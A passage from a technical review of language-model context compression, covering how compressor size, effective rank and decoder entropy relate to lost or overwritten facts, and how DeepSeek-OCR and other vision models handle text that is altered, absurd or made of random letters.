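| Qwen 32B | 14.6 | 23.9 |

On MuSiQue, every increase in compressor size lowers the score. By Feldman and Artzi's formula, the 0.6B compressor keeps 62% of the benefit of the full text, and the 32B compressor keeps 23%. On QASPER, the figures are 47% and 32%. These results are in some ways stronger evidence than the two special tests, because they have both baselines and the questions were not chosen to be hard for these compressors.

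The results also show that a compressor with a high BLEU can still lose much of the benefit of the text. The 0.6B compressor has a BLEU of 0.95 on FineWeb text at 4x, but loses more than a third of the benefit on MuSiQue and half on QASPER. With the 32B compressor, exact match on MuSiQue is 0.5%, lower than the 2.7% with no text, although its F1 score is higher. This could be a misprint, or the answers may contain the right words along with others.

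In-context learning showed a smaller decline. The researchers compressed the worked examples, but not the question, in prompts for five reasoning tasks, such as working out dates and tracking objects that people swap. Average accuracy was 50.0% without examples and 70.4% with the full examples. With compressed examples, it was 65.2% for the 0.6B compressor, 60.8% for the 8B and 60.9% for the 32B. The gap of about four points is roughly twice the standard error for about 1,200 test questions, so this result is suggestive at best.

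### Do larger compressors do better or worse?

Larger compressors do better in most other comparisons. When Ye and colleagues retrained ICAE on Llama models, its F1 score on questions was 56.2 with a 1B model and 70.4 with an 8B one. *No Mean Feat* divides each compressed model's score by that of an uncompressed model of the same size, and this ratio rises with model size across four sizes of Qwen3. In both cases, the decoder grew with the compressor. Dividing by the uncompressed score removes a larger decoder's general advantage at answering questions, but a larger decoder may also be better at reading memory tokens.

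Models that compress by writing shorter text also improve with size. *Less Is More* (2025) trained compressors to shorten retrieved documents. Answers based on the shortened documents scored higher in exact match than those based on the full documents, by 1 to 4 points with a 1B compressor and 3 to 9 points with a 3B one. In *Thinking as Compression* (2026), which shares several authors with Guo and colleagues' paper, accuracy rose clearly as the compressor grew from 1.7B to 4B, then almost levelled off up to 14B. The model that answered the questions was the same throughout.

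He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, had small models write summaries from which a larger model answered questions. On patient records, compressors with seven or eight billion weights led to up to 3.1 times as many correct answers as ones with 1 to 1.5 billion. The larger ones also wrote shorter summaries. To measure how much a summary holds about its source without asking questions, He and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the two. For a summary $s$ of a document $d$, they compared two probabilities:

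$$\text{score}(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid d)}{\text{mean of } P(s \mid d') \text{ over all documents } d'}.$$

The estimate is the average score of all the summaries. It is high when summaries are much more probable given their own documents than given the others. It rose with compressor size, but it is a poor test of faithfulness. A summary of the fire engine sale that names the wrong village as the buyer is still far more probable given the record of that sale than given a record of something else.

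Their accuracy results are stronger evidence, though their task is easier than Guo and colleagues' task. The compressor receives the question before it writes the summary, so it can copy out one relevant fact and leave out the rest. Even so, 36.3% of the compressors' errors were summaries that contained a wrong answer, compared with 33.3% that contained no answer.

The two bodies of evidence overlap less than they seem to. The text compressors in these studies have at most about 14 billion weights, and Ye and colleagues' ICAE has 8 billion. In Guo and colleagues' special tests, the Qwen compressors' scores hardly differ up to 4B and fall sharply only at 32B. The real disagreement is over MuSiQue, where the Qwen compressors' scores decline from the smallest model onwards. Guo and colleagues limit their conclusions to compressors trained this way to produce memory tokens, and note that methods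 that copy or select text may behave differently.

The nearest thing to an independent check comes from Li and colleagues, who enlarged a soft compressor from 0.6B to 4B and kept the same 4B decoder. The decoder trained along with the compressor. At 16x they obtained these scores:

| Test | 0.6B compressor | 4B compressor |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 75.1 | 71.3 |
| RULER, 8,000 tokens | 70.2 | 66.9 |
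| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 65.9 | 62.0 |
| Mixed long-text tasks (LongBench) | 37.3 | 39.0 |
| Questions on patient records (LongHealth) | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.1 | 83.2 |

The larger compressor did worse at finding arbitrary details and slightly better at everything else. This fits the idea that a larger compressor can keep the general sense of a text while losing specific details. But the differences are only two to four points, RULER contains no contradicted facts or swapped roles, and the larger compressor completed slightly fewer training steps.

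Li and colleagues also tried an 8B decoder. It reached a much lower training loss than the 4B decoder but scored below it on five of the six tests. They suspect that their data and settings, which they had tuned for the 4B decoder, did not suit the 8B one. The same could be true of the 32B and 90B compressors. To find out, researchers would need to search for the best learning rate separately at each size, then test the compressors on unfiltered questions and report full-text scores alongside the results.

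## Why expected text replaces what the source says

When a decoder restores a text from memory tokens, it relies partly on those tokens and partly on what its training makes likely. If the tokens give only weak evidence for an unusual word, the decoder may write the usual one. This explains how a single fact is overwritten, but not why the largest compressors did poorly, because all nine compressors fed the same decoder. Guo and colleagues therefore examined the memory tokens and found that faithfulness tends to fall when the tokens vary in more directions and when the decoder is less certain of the next word. Most of this evidence is correlational.

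### The white strawberry in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how the expected word can win. Suppose a source mentions a white strawberry. Before it takes the memory tokens into account, the decoder gives "red" a probability of 0.98 and "white" a probability of 0.02, so the odds are 49 to 1 against white. The memory tokens favour white by 10 to 1, which means that a text with a white strawberry is ten times as likely to produce them as a text with a red one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the two ratios:

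$$\frac{P(\text{white} \mid \mathbf{Z})}{P(\text{red} \mid \mathbf{Z})} = \frac{P(\mathbf{Z} \mid \text{white})}{P(\mathbf{Z} \mid \text{red})} \times \frac{P(\text{white})}{P(\text{red})} = 10 \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.20.$$

"White" now has a probability of about 17%. A decoder that always writes the most likely word writes "red", even though the memory tokens indicated "white".

White becomes the likelier word only when the evidence favors it by more than 49 to 1. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so the threshold is $\log_2 49$, or about 5.6 bits. If the decoder assigns red a probability of 0.998, the odds against white are 499 to 1 and the threshold is about 9 bits. The same memory tokens can therefore carry enough evidence for a slightly unusual fact but not for a very unusual one.

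A decoder trained to read memory tokens would approach the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, because they give the lowest average loss, although language models do not apply the rule explicitly. Guo and colleagues' decoder is frozen and was not trained to read memory tokens, so the rule is only a rough guide for their system.

The example also shows how overwriting differs from some cases of semantic drift. When the decoder has no reason to expect either Arle or Brook to be the seller of the fire engine, the slightest evidence for Arle is enough for it to choose Arle. If it still swaps the villages, the memory tokens held almost nothing about who sold the engine, or pointed to the wrong village. But some relations have an expected direction. A decoder could reverse an unlikely sentence like "The patient examined the doctor" for the same reason that it turns a white strawberry red.

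### Why average scores reward the usual guess

Suppose the memory tokens carry a colour signal that is right in 10 of every 11 texts, the same 10 to 1 evidence as before. A decoder that always follows the signal gets the colour right 91% of the time. A decoder that ignores the signal and always writes "red" is right 98% of the time, so it has the higher average accuracy even though it gets every white strawberry wrong.

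Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1959, describes this trade-off in general. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (2024) applies the theory to language models and gives the standard definition of the distortion-rate function:

$$D^*(R) = \inf\{D \ge 0 : (R, D) \text{ is achievable}\}.$$

Here $R$ is the number of bits available for each item, $D$ is the average distortion (the error under a chosen measure), and "inf" means the lowest value that $D$ can approach. No pair of encoder and decoder can achieve an average distortion below $D^*(R)$.

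If distortion is the share of wrong colours, then $D^*(0) = 0.02$ in the strawberry example, because always writing "red" takes no bits and is wrong 2% of the time. Getting every colour right takes an average of only 0.14 bits per text, because an efficient code uses almost no space for red strawberries and several bits for the rare white one. A compressor can therefore keep exceptions even under a tight bit limit, but one that has not learned to give them extra space will lose them, and its average score will be only slightly worse.

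Knowledge shared by the encoder and decoder can also cause compression to replace what the source says. An encoder can leave out information the decoder already has, such as the fact that grass is green or the sky is blue, to use the examples in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*. This saves space without causing errors as long as the encoder still transmits the exceptions. The paper also uses shared knowledge to remove spelling errors from text. A correctly spelled word takes fewer bits to describe than a misspelled one, so a short, approximate description of the text tends to restore the correct spelling. The same process could change "white strawberry" to "red strawberry" even when the source is correct.

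The best output also depends on how the distortion measure weights different errors. If it penalizes overwriting an exception five times as heavily as inventing one, "white" is the better output when the evidence favors it 10 to 1, even though its probability is only 17%.

In work on graphs and images, Shulman (2026) notes in *Relational Compression* that doing well on one measure of fidelity does not guarantee doing well on another. Training a compressor to restore individual tokens puts little extra weight on preserving who sold the fire engine to whom.

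### The same decoder for every compressor

Larger compressors could do worse because their memory tokens give the decoder weaker evidence. The decoder's own expectations cannot explain the difference, since the decoder is fixed. If a small compressor's tokens favour white by 100 to 1, the decoder gives white a probability of 67% and writes it. If a large compressor's tokens favour white by only 10 to 1, the same decoder writes "red". The large compressor may have encoded the colour too faintly, or it may have encoded the wrong colour, since a compressor is itself a language model with expectations about strawberries. A decoder with weaker expectations could still recover a faint "white", but changing the decoder would not help if the compressor had already replaced the colour.

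Results with a smaller decoder also suggest that the decoder's expectations are not the main cause. A smaller decoder should store fewer facts and so have weaker expectations. But when Guo and colleagues paired the 4B Qwen compressor with a 0.6B decoder at 16x compression, accuracy on ConflictQA was 0.62, compared with 0.94 for the usual 8B decoder, and BLEU was 0.66 instead of 0.86. The larger decoder was evidently so much better at reading memory tokens that this outweighed any harm from its stronger expectations.

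### Gist and detail

Guo and colleagues propose that a compressor can store the general sense of a passage well and still leave its details open. They write $X$ for the source, $Z$ for the memory tokens and $S$ for the gist, a coarse summary that the source fully determines. The information in the memory tokens then splits into two parts:

$$I(X; Z) = I(S; Z) + I(X; Z \mid S).$$

$I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The memory tokens' information about the source is the sum of their information about its gist and their information about its details once the gist is known.

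Suppose a passage takes 100 bits to specify, 30 for the gist and 70 for the details, and the decoder can extract 80 bits from the memory tokens. If those 80 bits include the whole gist, they cover only 50 of the 70 bits of detail, and 20 are missing. About a million different passages ($2^{20}$) then fit the memory tokens equally well. They all have the right gist, and the decoder's learned probabilities determine which one it writes.

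The formula holds for compressors of any size, so it explains the effect of size only if larger compressors store less detail. Guo and colleagues test that condition indirectly by measuring the decoder's uncertainty. Memory tokens have far more raw capacity than the text needs, so storing the gist need not leave less room for detail. The results for the 90B Llama compressor also fit this account poorly, because it did badly on questions about both the main topic and the details.

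He and colleagues appear to have found the opposite with compressors that write summaries. Their 7B Qwen-2.5 model conveyed 5.4 times as much mutual information per token as the 1.5B version. But their estimate of mutual information cannot exceed $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of documents compared. With 20 documents, the limit is 4.3 bits, which is less than the evidence needed to establish that a strawberry is white when the odds against it are 49 to 1.

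Scores on this measure stopped rising for the largest Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 compressors when they summarised patient records, and from 3B parameters upward when they summarised financial reports. Beyond that point, the estimate cannot detect further detail. It mostly reflects gist, so the two studies do not conflict here.

### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how many directions a set of vectors varies in, and counts weak directions for less than strong ones. The calculation starts by stacking the vectors into a table and finding its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which give the strength of the variation along perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and then

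$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Four equal singular values give shares of 0.25 each and an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an effective rank of about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

Guo and colleagues argue that memory tokens with a high effective rank spread the source over a broad range of meanings, which leaves more room for the model's own beliefs to interfere. They link this measure to knowledge overwriting. Effective rank rises with size in both model families:

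| Compressor | Numbers per vector | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 1,024 | 857 |
| Qwen 1.7B | 2,048 | 1,033 |
| Qwen 4B | 2,560 | 1,067 |
| Qwen 8B | 4,096 | 1,134 |
| Qwen 32B | 5,120 | 1,169 |
| Llama 1B | 2,048 | 975 |
| Llama 3B | 3,072 | 1,073 |
| Llama 11B | 4,096 | 1,149 |
| Llama 90B | 8,192 | 1,194 |

The vectors also get longer, and their length grows much faster than their effective rank. As a share of vector length, effective rank falls from more than 80% to 23% across the Qwen models and from 48% to 15% across the Llama models. By this measure, the largest compressors use the smallest part of the space available to them. Guo and colleagues conclude that large compressors form broader structures that are still low-dimensional for their width. But the absolute figure rises while the share falls, and it is not obvious which should matter for faithfulness. Part of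 the absolute rise is unavoidable, because vectors of 1,024 numbers cannot have an effective rank above 1,024.

The growth in effective rank also does not match the loss of faithfulness well across model sizes. Effective rank rises by 21% between the 0.6B and 1.7B Qwen compressors, which are about equally faithful, but by only 3% between 8B and 32B, where accuracy on contradicted facts drops sharply. If effective rank were the main cause, the 3% rise would have to reduce faithfulness far more than the 21% rise.

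Guo and colleagues tracked one compressor, Qwen 0.6B at 16x, through 8,000 training steps to separate effective rank from size. Its effective rank rose quickly, peaked at around step 2,000 and then declined. They suggest that the compressor first learns enough directions to tell texts apart and then discards unnecessary ones. After the peak, lower effective rank went with higher accuracy on contradicted facts (correlation −0.93, rank-order correlation −0.996).

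These correlations are much weaker evidence than they look. The published p-values correspond to a sample of 23 points, probably successive measurements from the same run. Any quantity that falls steadily during training will correlate strongly with any quantity that rises steadily, whether or not one affects the other. The number of remaining training steps would have correlated about as strongly as effective rank did.

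### Conditional entropy

Conditional entropy measures how unsure the decoder is about each next token. Guo and colleagues give the decoder the memory tokens and the correct text so far, a procedure called teacher forcing, and record the probability $p_v$ that it gives to each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The entropy at that position, in bits, is

$$H = \sum_{v} p_v \log_2 \frac{1}{p_v}.$$

They then average the entropy over all the tokens in the passage. If the decoder gives "Arle" and "Brook" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy at that token is 1 bit. If it gives one of them 0.98 and the other 0.02, the entropy is 0.14 bits.

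Entropy shows whether the decoder is sure, but not whether it is right. The strawberry example makes the difference clear:

| Evidence for white | Probability of white | Likeliest word | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | red | 0.14 bits |
| 10 to 1 | 17% | red | 0.66 bits |
| 49 to 1 | 50% | tie | 1.00 bit |
| 1,000 to 1 | 95% | white | 0.27 bits |

Entropy is lowest when the memory tokens contain nothing about the colour and the decoder assigns high probability to the wrong word. It rises as the evidence improves and falls again only after "white" becomes more likely than the wrong word. Low entropy therefore doesn't rule out knowledge overwriting. Entropy is better suited to detecting lost relations between equally plausible candidates, and Guo and colleagues link it to semantic drift.

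Entropy falls as model size increases from 0.6B to 4B, then rises up to 90B. This pattern matches the accuracy results better than effective rank does, because the 4B compressor was among the most faithful and the largest were the least faithful. Entropy fell steadily as the 0.6B compressor trained.

Accuracy on relation questions was lower for passages with higher entropy, with a correlation of −0.82. Guo and colleagues present this as confirmation of a causal mechanism, but differences in passage difficulty could also explain it. A list of unfamiliar names and figures would produce both high entropy and wrong answers from any compressor.

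The experiment on loss weights is more informative because the researchers varied the weights and compared the results. For the 0.6B and 4B compressors at 4x, giving equal weight to restoring the passage and predicting what follows produced the lowest entropy and the best accuracy. This does not establish that lower entropy caused the better accuracy, since changing the training loss also changes other properties of the memory tokens.

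The entropy results also seem to conflict with the reconstruction scores. When a decoder's probabilities are accurate, its average entropy equals its average loss on the same text. Guo and colleagues report that larger compressors have lower reconstruction error, so entropy should be lower too. The decoder may be underconfident when it reads the large compressors' tokens, or the two measurements may come from different passages. Measuring both on the same passages would show which explanation is right.

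### Trimming the weakest directions

Guo and colleagues also altered the memory tokens directly. They took the 8B Qwen compressor's tokens at 16x, ordered the directions of variation from strongest to weakest, and removed the weakest ones without retraining anything. The table compares the results with those of the untrimmed 4B compressor:

| Memory tokens | BLEU | Contradicted facts (ConflictQA) | Relations (FineWeb) |
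|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrimmed | 0.862 | 0.941 | 0.823 |
| 8B, untrimmed | 0.842 | 0.893 | 0.729 |
| 8B, 90% of the spectrum kept | 0.849 | 0.910 | 0.745 |
| 8B, 75% kept | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.669 |
| 8B, 50% kept | 0.728 | 0.731 | 0.584 |

Light trimming raised all three scores, closing about a third of the gap to the 4B compressor on contradicted facts and less than a fifth on relations. Deeper trimming lowered the scores by much more than light trimming raised them.

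This is the best evidence that the weakest directions contribute to the errors, because the compressor, the decoder and the passages stayed the same. But the gains are under two points and have no error bars. Removing weak variation often helps when a signal is noisy, so the same cut might also improve the 4B compressor. In that case, the weak directions would not explain why larger compressors do worse. The test also used the 8B compressor, while the sharpest losses appear at 32B and 90B.

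The results also show that a low effective rank is not enough to ensure good answers. After the light cut, the 8B compressor's variation was about as concentrated as that of the 4B compressor late in training, but its answers were still worse. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that two sets of memory tokens can have similar effective ranks and preserve different things. They once called effective rank a "mechanistic culprit", but in their limitations section they describe both measures as diagnostic probes, not a complete causal account.

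### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could measure the evidence in the memory tokens directly. They would compress a passage with a white strawberry, record the odds that the decoder gives to "white" over "red", and repeat this with the colour word deleted from the source. The change in the odds is the evidence that the compressor passed on. A second test would use facts with no expected answer, such as which village sold the fire engine. The explanations predict different results:

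| Explanation | White strawberry | Seller of the fire engine |
|---|---|---|
| The compressor encodes the colour faintly and the decoder fills in the usual one | Evidence for white, but less than the decoder needs | Mostly right |
| The compressor encodes the usual colour | Evidence for red | Mostly right |
| The compressor loses details of every kind | Little evidence for either colour | Often wrong |

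The existing results tend to support the last row, because the large compressors lost at least as much accuracy on relations as on contradicted facts. However, many of those relations may have had an expected direction. Testing pairs such as "the doctor examined the patient" and "the patient examined the doctor" would help separate the two explanations. If expectations cause the errors, the unusual sentence should turn into the usual one far more often than the reverse. The two changes should be about equally common if the compressor fails to preserve who did what and the decoder favors neither sentence.

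The same measurement could help show whether the facts about Mr. Tree in the gist-token experiment were lost or only hard to find.

Testing whether effective rank is a cause requires training compressors of the same size with different limits on how widely their memory tokens may vary. If it is a cause, a lower limit should improve accuracy on contradicted facts until it starts to remove information about the source. Entropy should be compared between compressors on the same passage, so that differences in difficulty between passages don't affect the result. If tuning the learning rate for each size closed the gap between the 4B and 32B compressors, there would be no effect of size for rank or entropy to explain.

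## DeepSeek-OCR: how much is read and how much is guessed

DeepSeek-OCR compresses text by reading a picture of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model in 2025 and reported that it restored pages with about 97% precision at compression ratios below 10x. When outside researchers gave it pages of random letters in January 2026, precision fell to between 20% and 62%, depending on the setting. It also replaced odd words with familiar ones, even where the odd word was clearly printed. The researchers concluded that most of its accuracy comes from guessing, but their results support only a narrower claim.

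### Text as an image

Optical compression starts by rendering the text as an image. A vision encoder, a network that turns images into vectors, converts the image into vision tokens, which serve the same purpose as memory tokens. A language model then reconstructs the text from them. This saves space because one vision token can cover an area containing several words.

The encoder in Wei, Sun and Li (2025), *DeepSeek-OCR*, cuts a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image into 4,096 patches. One network processes the patches within small windows, a compressor reduces their number sixteenfold, and a second network relates the resulting 256 tokens to each other. The decoder has three billion weights and uses about 570 million of them for each token. Training adjusts the decoder as well as the encoder, so the decoder learns to read vision tokens, unlike the frozen one that Guo and colleagues used.

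The size of the image sets the number of tokens. Tiny mode shrinks the page to 512 by 512 pixels and produces 64 tokens, Small mode uses 640 by 640 pixels and 100 tokens, and Base mode uses 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and 256 tokens.

### What DeepSeek measured

Wei and colleagues tested Tiny and Small modes on 100 English pages from the Fox collection. Precision in such tests is usually the share of output words that match the page.

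| Text tokens on page | Pages | Tiny: ratio | Tiny: precision | Small: ratio | Small: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 10.5x | 96.5% | 6.7x | 98.5% |
| 700–800 | 28 | 11.8x | 93.8% | 7.5x | 97.3% |
| 800–900 | 28 | 13.2x | 83.8% | 8.5x | 96.8% |
| 900–1,000 | 14 | 15.1x | 85.9% | 9.7x | 96.8% |
| 1,000–1,100 | 11 | 16.5x | 79.3% | 10.6x | 91.5% |
| 1,100–1,200 | 8 | 17.7x | 76.4% | 11.3x | 89.8% |
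| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 19.7x | 59.1% | 12.6x | 87.1% |

The 97% figure comes from 77 pages, all processed in Small mode, and the figure of about 60% at 20x from four pages. Even 97% leaves about 18 wrong words on a 600-word page, though some of these are only formatting differences that the test counts as errors.

The compression ratio alone also doesn't determine precision. At about 10.5x, Tiny mode scored 96.5% on short pages, while Small mode scored 91.5% on longer ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that longer pages have more complex layouts and that their text blurs when the image shrinks. They also suggest that a chatbot could use this blur to let old parts of a conversation fade like human memories, by storing them as ever smaller images. They acknowledge that reading pages back is not enough to validate optical compression, and they plan to test whether details can be found in long texts.

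*DeepSeek-OCR 2* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2026) does not settle how much the model reads and how much it guesses. The new version replaces the second network in the encoder with a small language model and keeps the decoder's design. The score on OmniDocBench, a test of document reading, rose from 87.4 to 91.1. In DeepSeek's own use, the share of outputs that got stuck repeating themselves fell from 6.25% to 4.17% for users' images. But the new version uses between 256 and 1,120 tokens per page, so it has no equivalent of the 64-token and 100-token modes behind the original claims, and Wei and colleagues did not repeat the compression test.

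### Absurd words, misspellings and random letters

In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how much the original model depends on its knowledge of language. They took the text of 112 Fox pages, rendered it as clean images, and then altered it in several ways. In one test, they replaced important words with absurd ones of a similar shape, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". In others, they swapped two letters or shuffled all the letters in some of the words. The last test used only made-up words of two to ten random letters in mixed case. The correct answer was always the text shown in the image.

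| Text | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd words | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| All letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random letters throughout | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

In Base mode, which uses 256 tokens, DeepSeek-OCR read absurd sentences almost as accurately as ordinary ones, but misspellings caused more errors. If precision counts whole words and the extra errors all fall on the altered words, Base mode got roughly four in ten of those words wrong, and Tiny mode got nearly all of them wrong.

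The published examples show what some of these errors look like:

| Original word | Word in the image | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Squeaker | Square |
| published | breadboxed | rebroadcast |
| issues | whispers | whispers |
| already | ayreadl | already |
| repeated | eepetadr | expected |

"Ayreadl" is the clearest case of overwriting, because the image contains the misspelling and the output corrects it without marking the change. "Squeaker" became "Square", a more common word with the same first three letters. The model had no way of knowing that the original word was "Speaker", and did not restore it.

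### Language patterns and known facts

The model has learned which letters and words tend to occur together, and "ayreadl" breaks those patterns. But none of these examples contradicts a fact that the model learned. For instance, it has no stored information about whether a newspaper called the Squeaker exists. In contrast, a sentence about a white strawberry uses only common, correctly spelled words but conflicts with what the model learned about strawberries.

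A model could be bad at one and good at the other. The results for absurd sentences suggest that Base mode would usually read "white strawberry" correctly, but Liang and colleagues did not test contradicted facts.

Random letters are also a poor test of overwriting, because a string like "qUtjpy" has no familiar word for the model to restore. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) asked another model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to read one highlighted word on each of 500 pages. It restored the original word in 4.9% of cases when they had scrambled the inner letters, in 6.0% when they had substituted similar-looking letters, and never when they had replaced the word with random letters. Restoration peaked at 10% for scrambled words of six letters and did not occur in words of eight or more letters.

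### The comparison with PaddleOCR

Liang and colleagues gave the clean and random pages to other systems too. These are some of the results:

| System | Clean text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Small | 95.2% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Base | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| HunyuanOCR | 97.8% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| MonkeyOCR-3B | 97.4% | 80.0% |
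| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4% | 89.5% |

PaddleOCR finds the text on the page and recognises the characters in separate steps. It has 70 million weights and no large language model to predict text from context. Its score on random letters shows that the pages were legible, so DeepSeek-OCR's errors must come from how it processes the image.

But PaddleOCR does not compress anything, so it does not have to fit the page into 64 or 100 tokens or shrink it to 512 pixels. A page of 1,000 tokens has perhaps 4,500 letters and spaces, so in Tiny mode each one gets a square less than eight pixels wide, including its share of the margins and the gaps between lines. A person would struggle to read random letters at that size too. Giving PaddleOCR the same shrunken images would make the comparison fairer.

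A better comparison is with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which also reads with a language model but compresses far less, using an average of 3,949 vision tokens per page on OmniDocBench. It still scored lower on random letters than DeepSeek-OCR in Base mode. This result is easy to miss because Liang and colleagues left Base mode out of their comparison tables. Heavy compression therefore cannot be the only reason for the fall. Within DeepSeek-OCR, though, the number of tokens does matter, since precision triples from Tiny to Base.

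This test gives little support to the broader claim that pipelines are more robust than end-to-end systems, which go straight from image to text. The only other pipeline, MinerU, scored 8.9% even on clean text, because it mistook each page for a single block. Liang and colleagues classify MonkeyOCR, the second-best system on random letters, as end-to-end, but both DeepSeek papers classify it as a pipeline. It finds the parts of a page, then reads each with a language model, so its good result may come from reading smaller pieces at higher resolution.

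*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) later found the same contrast with more systems, using Ancient Greek and Arabic text with altered characters. The alterations raised DeepSeek-OCR's character error rate by 12.6 percentage points in Greek and 23.6 in Arabic, compared with 2.5 to 6.1 points for the two traditional recognisers. Changing the order of whole words hardly affected any system, which again suggests that spelling matters more than the sense of the sentence.

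### Is most of the accuracy guesswork?

Liang and colleagues conclude that knowledge of language inflates accuracy by 60–80% under compression. The figure seems to come from comparing the scores on clean and random text. The difference is 68 points in Tiny mode, 53 in Small and 36 in Base, so only the Tiny result falls within the claimed range.

Most correct words are probably both read and guessed, but the subtraction also assumes that each is only one or the other. Suppose the image shows that the blurred letter in "th_n" is either "e" or "o". The model's knowledge of English rules out "o", but without the image it could not have chosen between "then", "than" and "thin". As in the Bayes account of the white strawberry, evidence and expectation combine, and no fixed share of the result belongs to either.

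Random text is also harder for any code of limited size because, like the random tokens ICAE failed on, it carries several times as much information as ordinary text of the same length. Mixed capitals make it harder still, because without context only height separates "C" from "c" or "W" from "w", and the model's published output confuses both pairs. Whole-word scoring also magnifies small errors. If word lengths from two to ten letters are equally common and errors are independent, a precision of 61.7% corresponds to about 92% of letters correct, and 19.8% to about 72%. By this estimate, even Tiny mode reads a good deal of the text from the page.

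The tables contain some irregularities for long pages. In Tiny mode, precision on pages of 1,400 to 1,500 tokens falls from 64.5% to 1.9% when the words become absurd, but on the longest pages it rises from 13.7% to 40.6%. DeepSeek counted 100 Fox pages with up to 1,300 tokens, which leaves only 12 for the six longest groups, so a single page on which the model gets stuck can decide a group's score. The main result holds without these 12 pages. When the shorter groups are weighted by DeepSeek's page counts, precision falls by 10.7 points in Tiny mode, 3.3 in Small and less than 0.1 in Base. The fall in Base mode is even smaller than in the published average.

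The shuffle results contain a copying error. All 39 figures for individual length groups are the same in the tables for 5% and 10% of words shuffled, although the averages differ. In Tiny mode, the figures match only the 10% average, so the detailed results for 5% are probably missing. The error does not affect the results for swapped letters, absurd words or random text.

### Questions and long pages

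Liang and colleagues also asked multiple-choice questions about the pages. DeepSeek-OCR answered about 20% correctly from images, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. The model has had no training as a chatbot and scored only 27.7% even when it received the plain text, so the test is weak evidence for their conclusion that optical compression destroys the meaning needed for reasoning. Five other vision-language models (language models that also take images) scored between 23% and 28%. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had transcribed the clean pages with 98.1% precision, so there was probably a problem with the question format.

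Their test of long texts is more useful. They rendered up to 20,000 tokens of a story as a single image and found that every mode failed completely by 10,500 tokens. This does not show a general limit on context length, because spreading the story over several images would avoid the problem, though it would use more tokens.

The first errors are more revealing than the collapse. At 2,500 tokens in Base mode, a ratio of just under 10x, the output was fluent and almost complete. But the character Lin Mian had become Lin Man, Xingfu Road had become Yingxiu Road, and the bookstore had become a second-hand bookstore. A reader cannot correct details like these from context. At 3,000 tokens, the story opened with an invented sentence about the growth of the Internet.

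### How the picture changed with later models

Overwriting becomes much rarer with more tokens. Lee and colleagues tested DeepSeek-OCR 2 and 14 other systems on 500 English pages of about 600 words each, with about 5% of the characters altered. DeepSeek-OCR 2 misread 6.0% of the altered words, and 13.5% of those errors restored the original spelling, so this happened to less than 1% of all altered words. Lee and colleagues sometimes describe such percentages as shares of all altered words, but in their table they are shares of errors. With up to 1,120 vision tokens for a page of this length, there may have been little compression, so the result does not show that the 64-token mode is reliable.

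DeepSeek-OCR 2 also misread more of the unaltered words when scrambled words appeared on the same page, with its error rate on them rising from 2.0% to 4.4%. But a language model can read scrambled words accurately. Gemini-3-Flash misread 0.6% of them, about as few as the traditional recogniser Tesseract, and none of its errors restored the original word.

A familiar word in the output does not prove that the model guessed it without using the image, either. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested three other models on the Greek pages, comparing the probability of each output token with and without the image. The image contributed less to olmOCR's wrong but real words than to its ordinary misreadings, but for Qwen3-VL-8B it contributed more. "Square" could therefore be a misreading of a blurred "Squeaker" rather than a guess, and the output alone cannot show which.

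Code is a demanding test because one wrong symbol can break a program. *Seeing is Coding* (2026) had models copy code from compressed images. Most stayed reasonably accurate up to 4x compression but declined rapidly at 8x, while Gemini-3 declined gradually. *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* (2026) compared images with shortened text. The images blurred individual symbols but kept more of the program than the shortened text, which left parts out but kept the remaining symbols exact.

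*Context Cascade Compression* drops the image and feeds text tokens directly into a compressor, which avoids problems with blur and page layout. It outperformed DeepSeek-OCR at every compression ratio in the same kind of test. That test used ordinary text, so it does not show whether the method relies less on guessing.

*When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can still read compressed pages accurately but write more of these steps, which can use up the saving from compression. Compression produced a net saving for Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek's model but not for Qwen or GLM.

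### PAR and other repairs

In *PAR*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a test set called GlitchText and found that models rely less on the image as their output gets longer. They describe this as reciting familiar text instead of reading it. This is closer to a conflict with stored knowledge than random letters are. Their method, Positional Perturbation and Attention Recycling (PAR), is meant to make a model attend to the image again without retraining.

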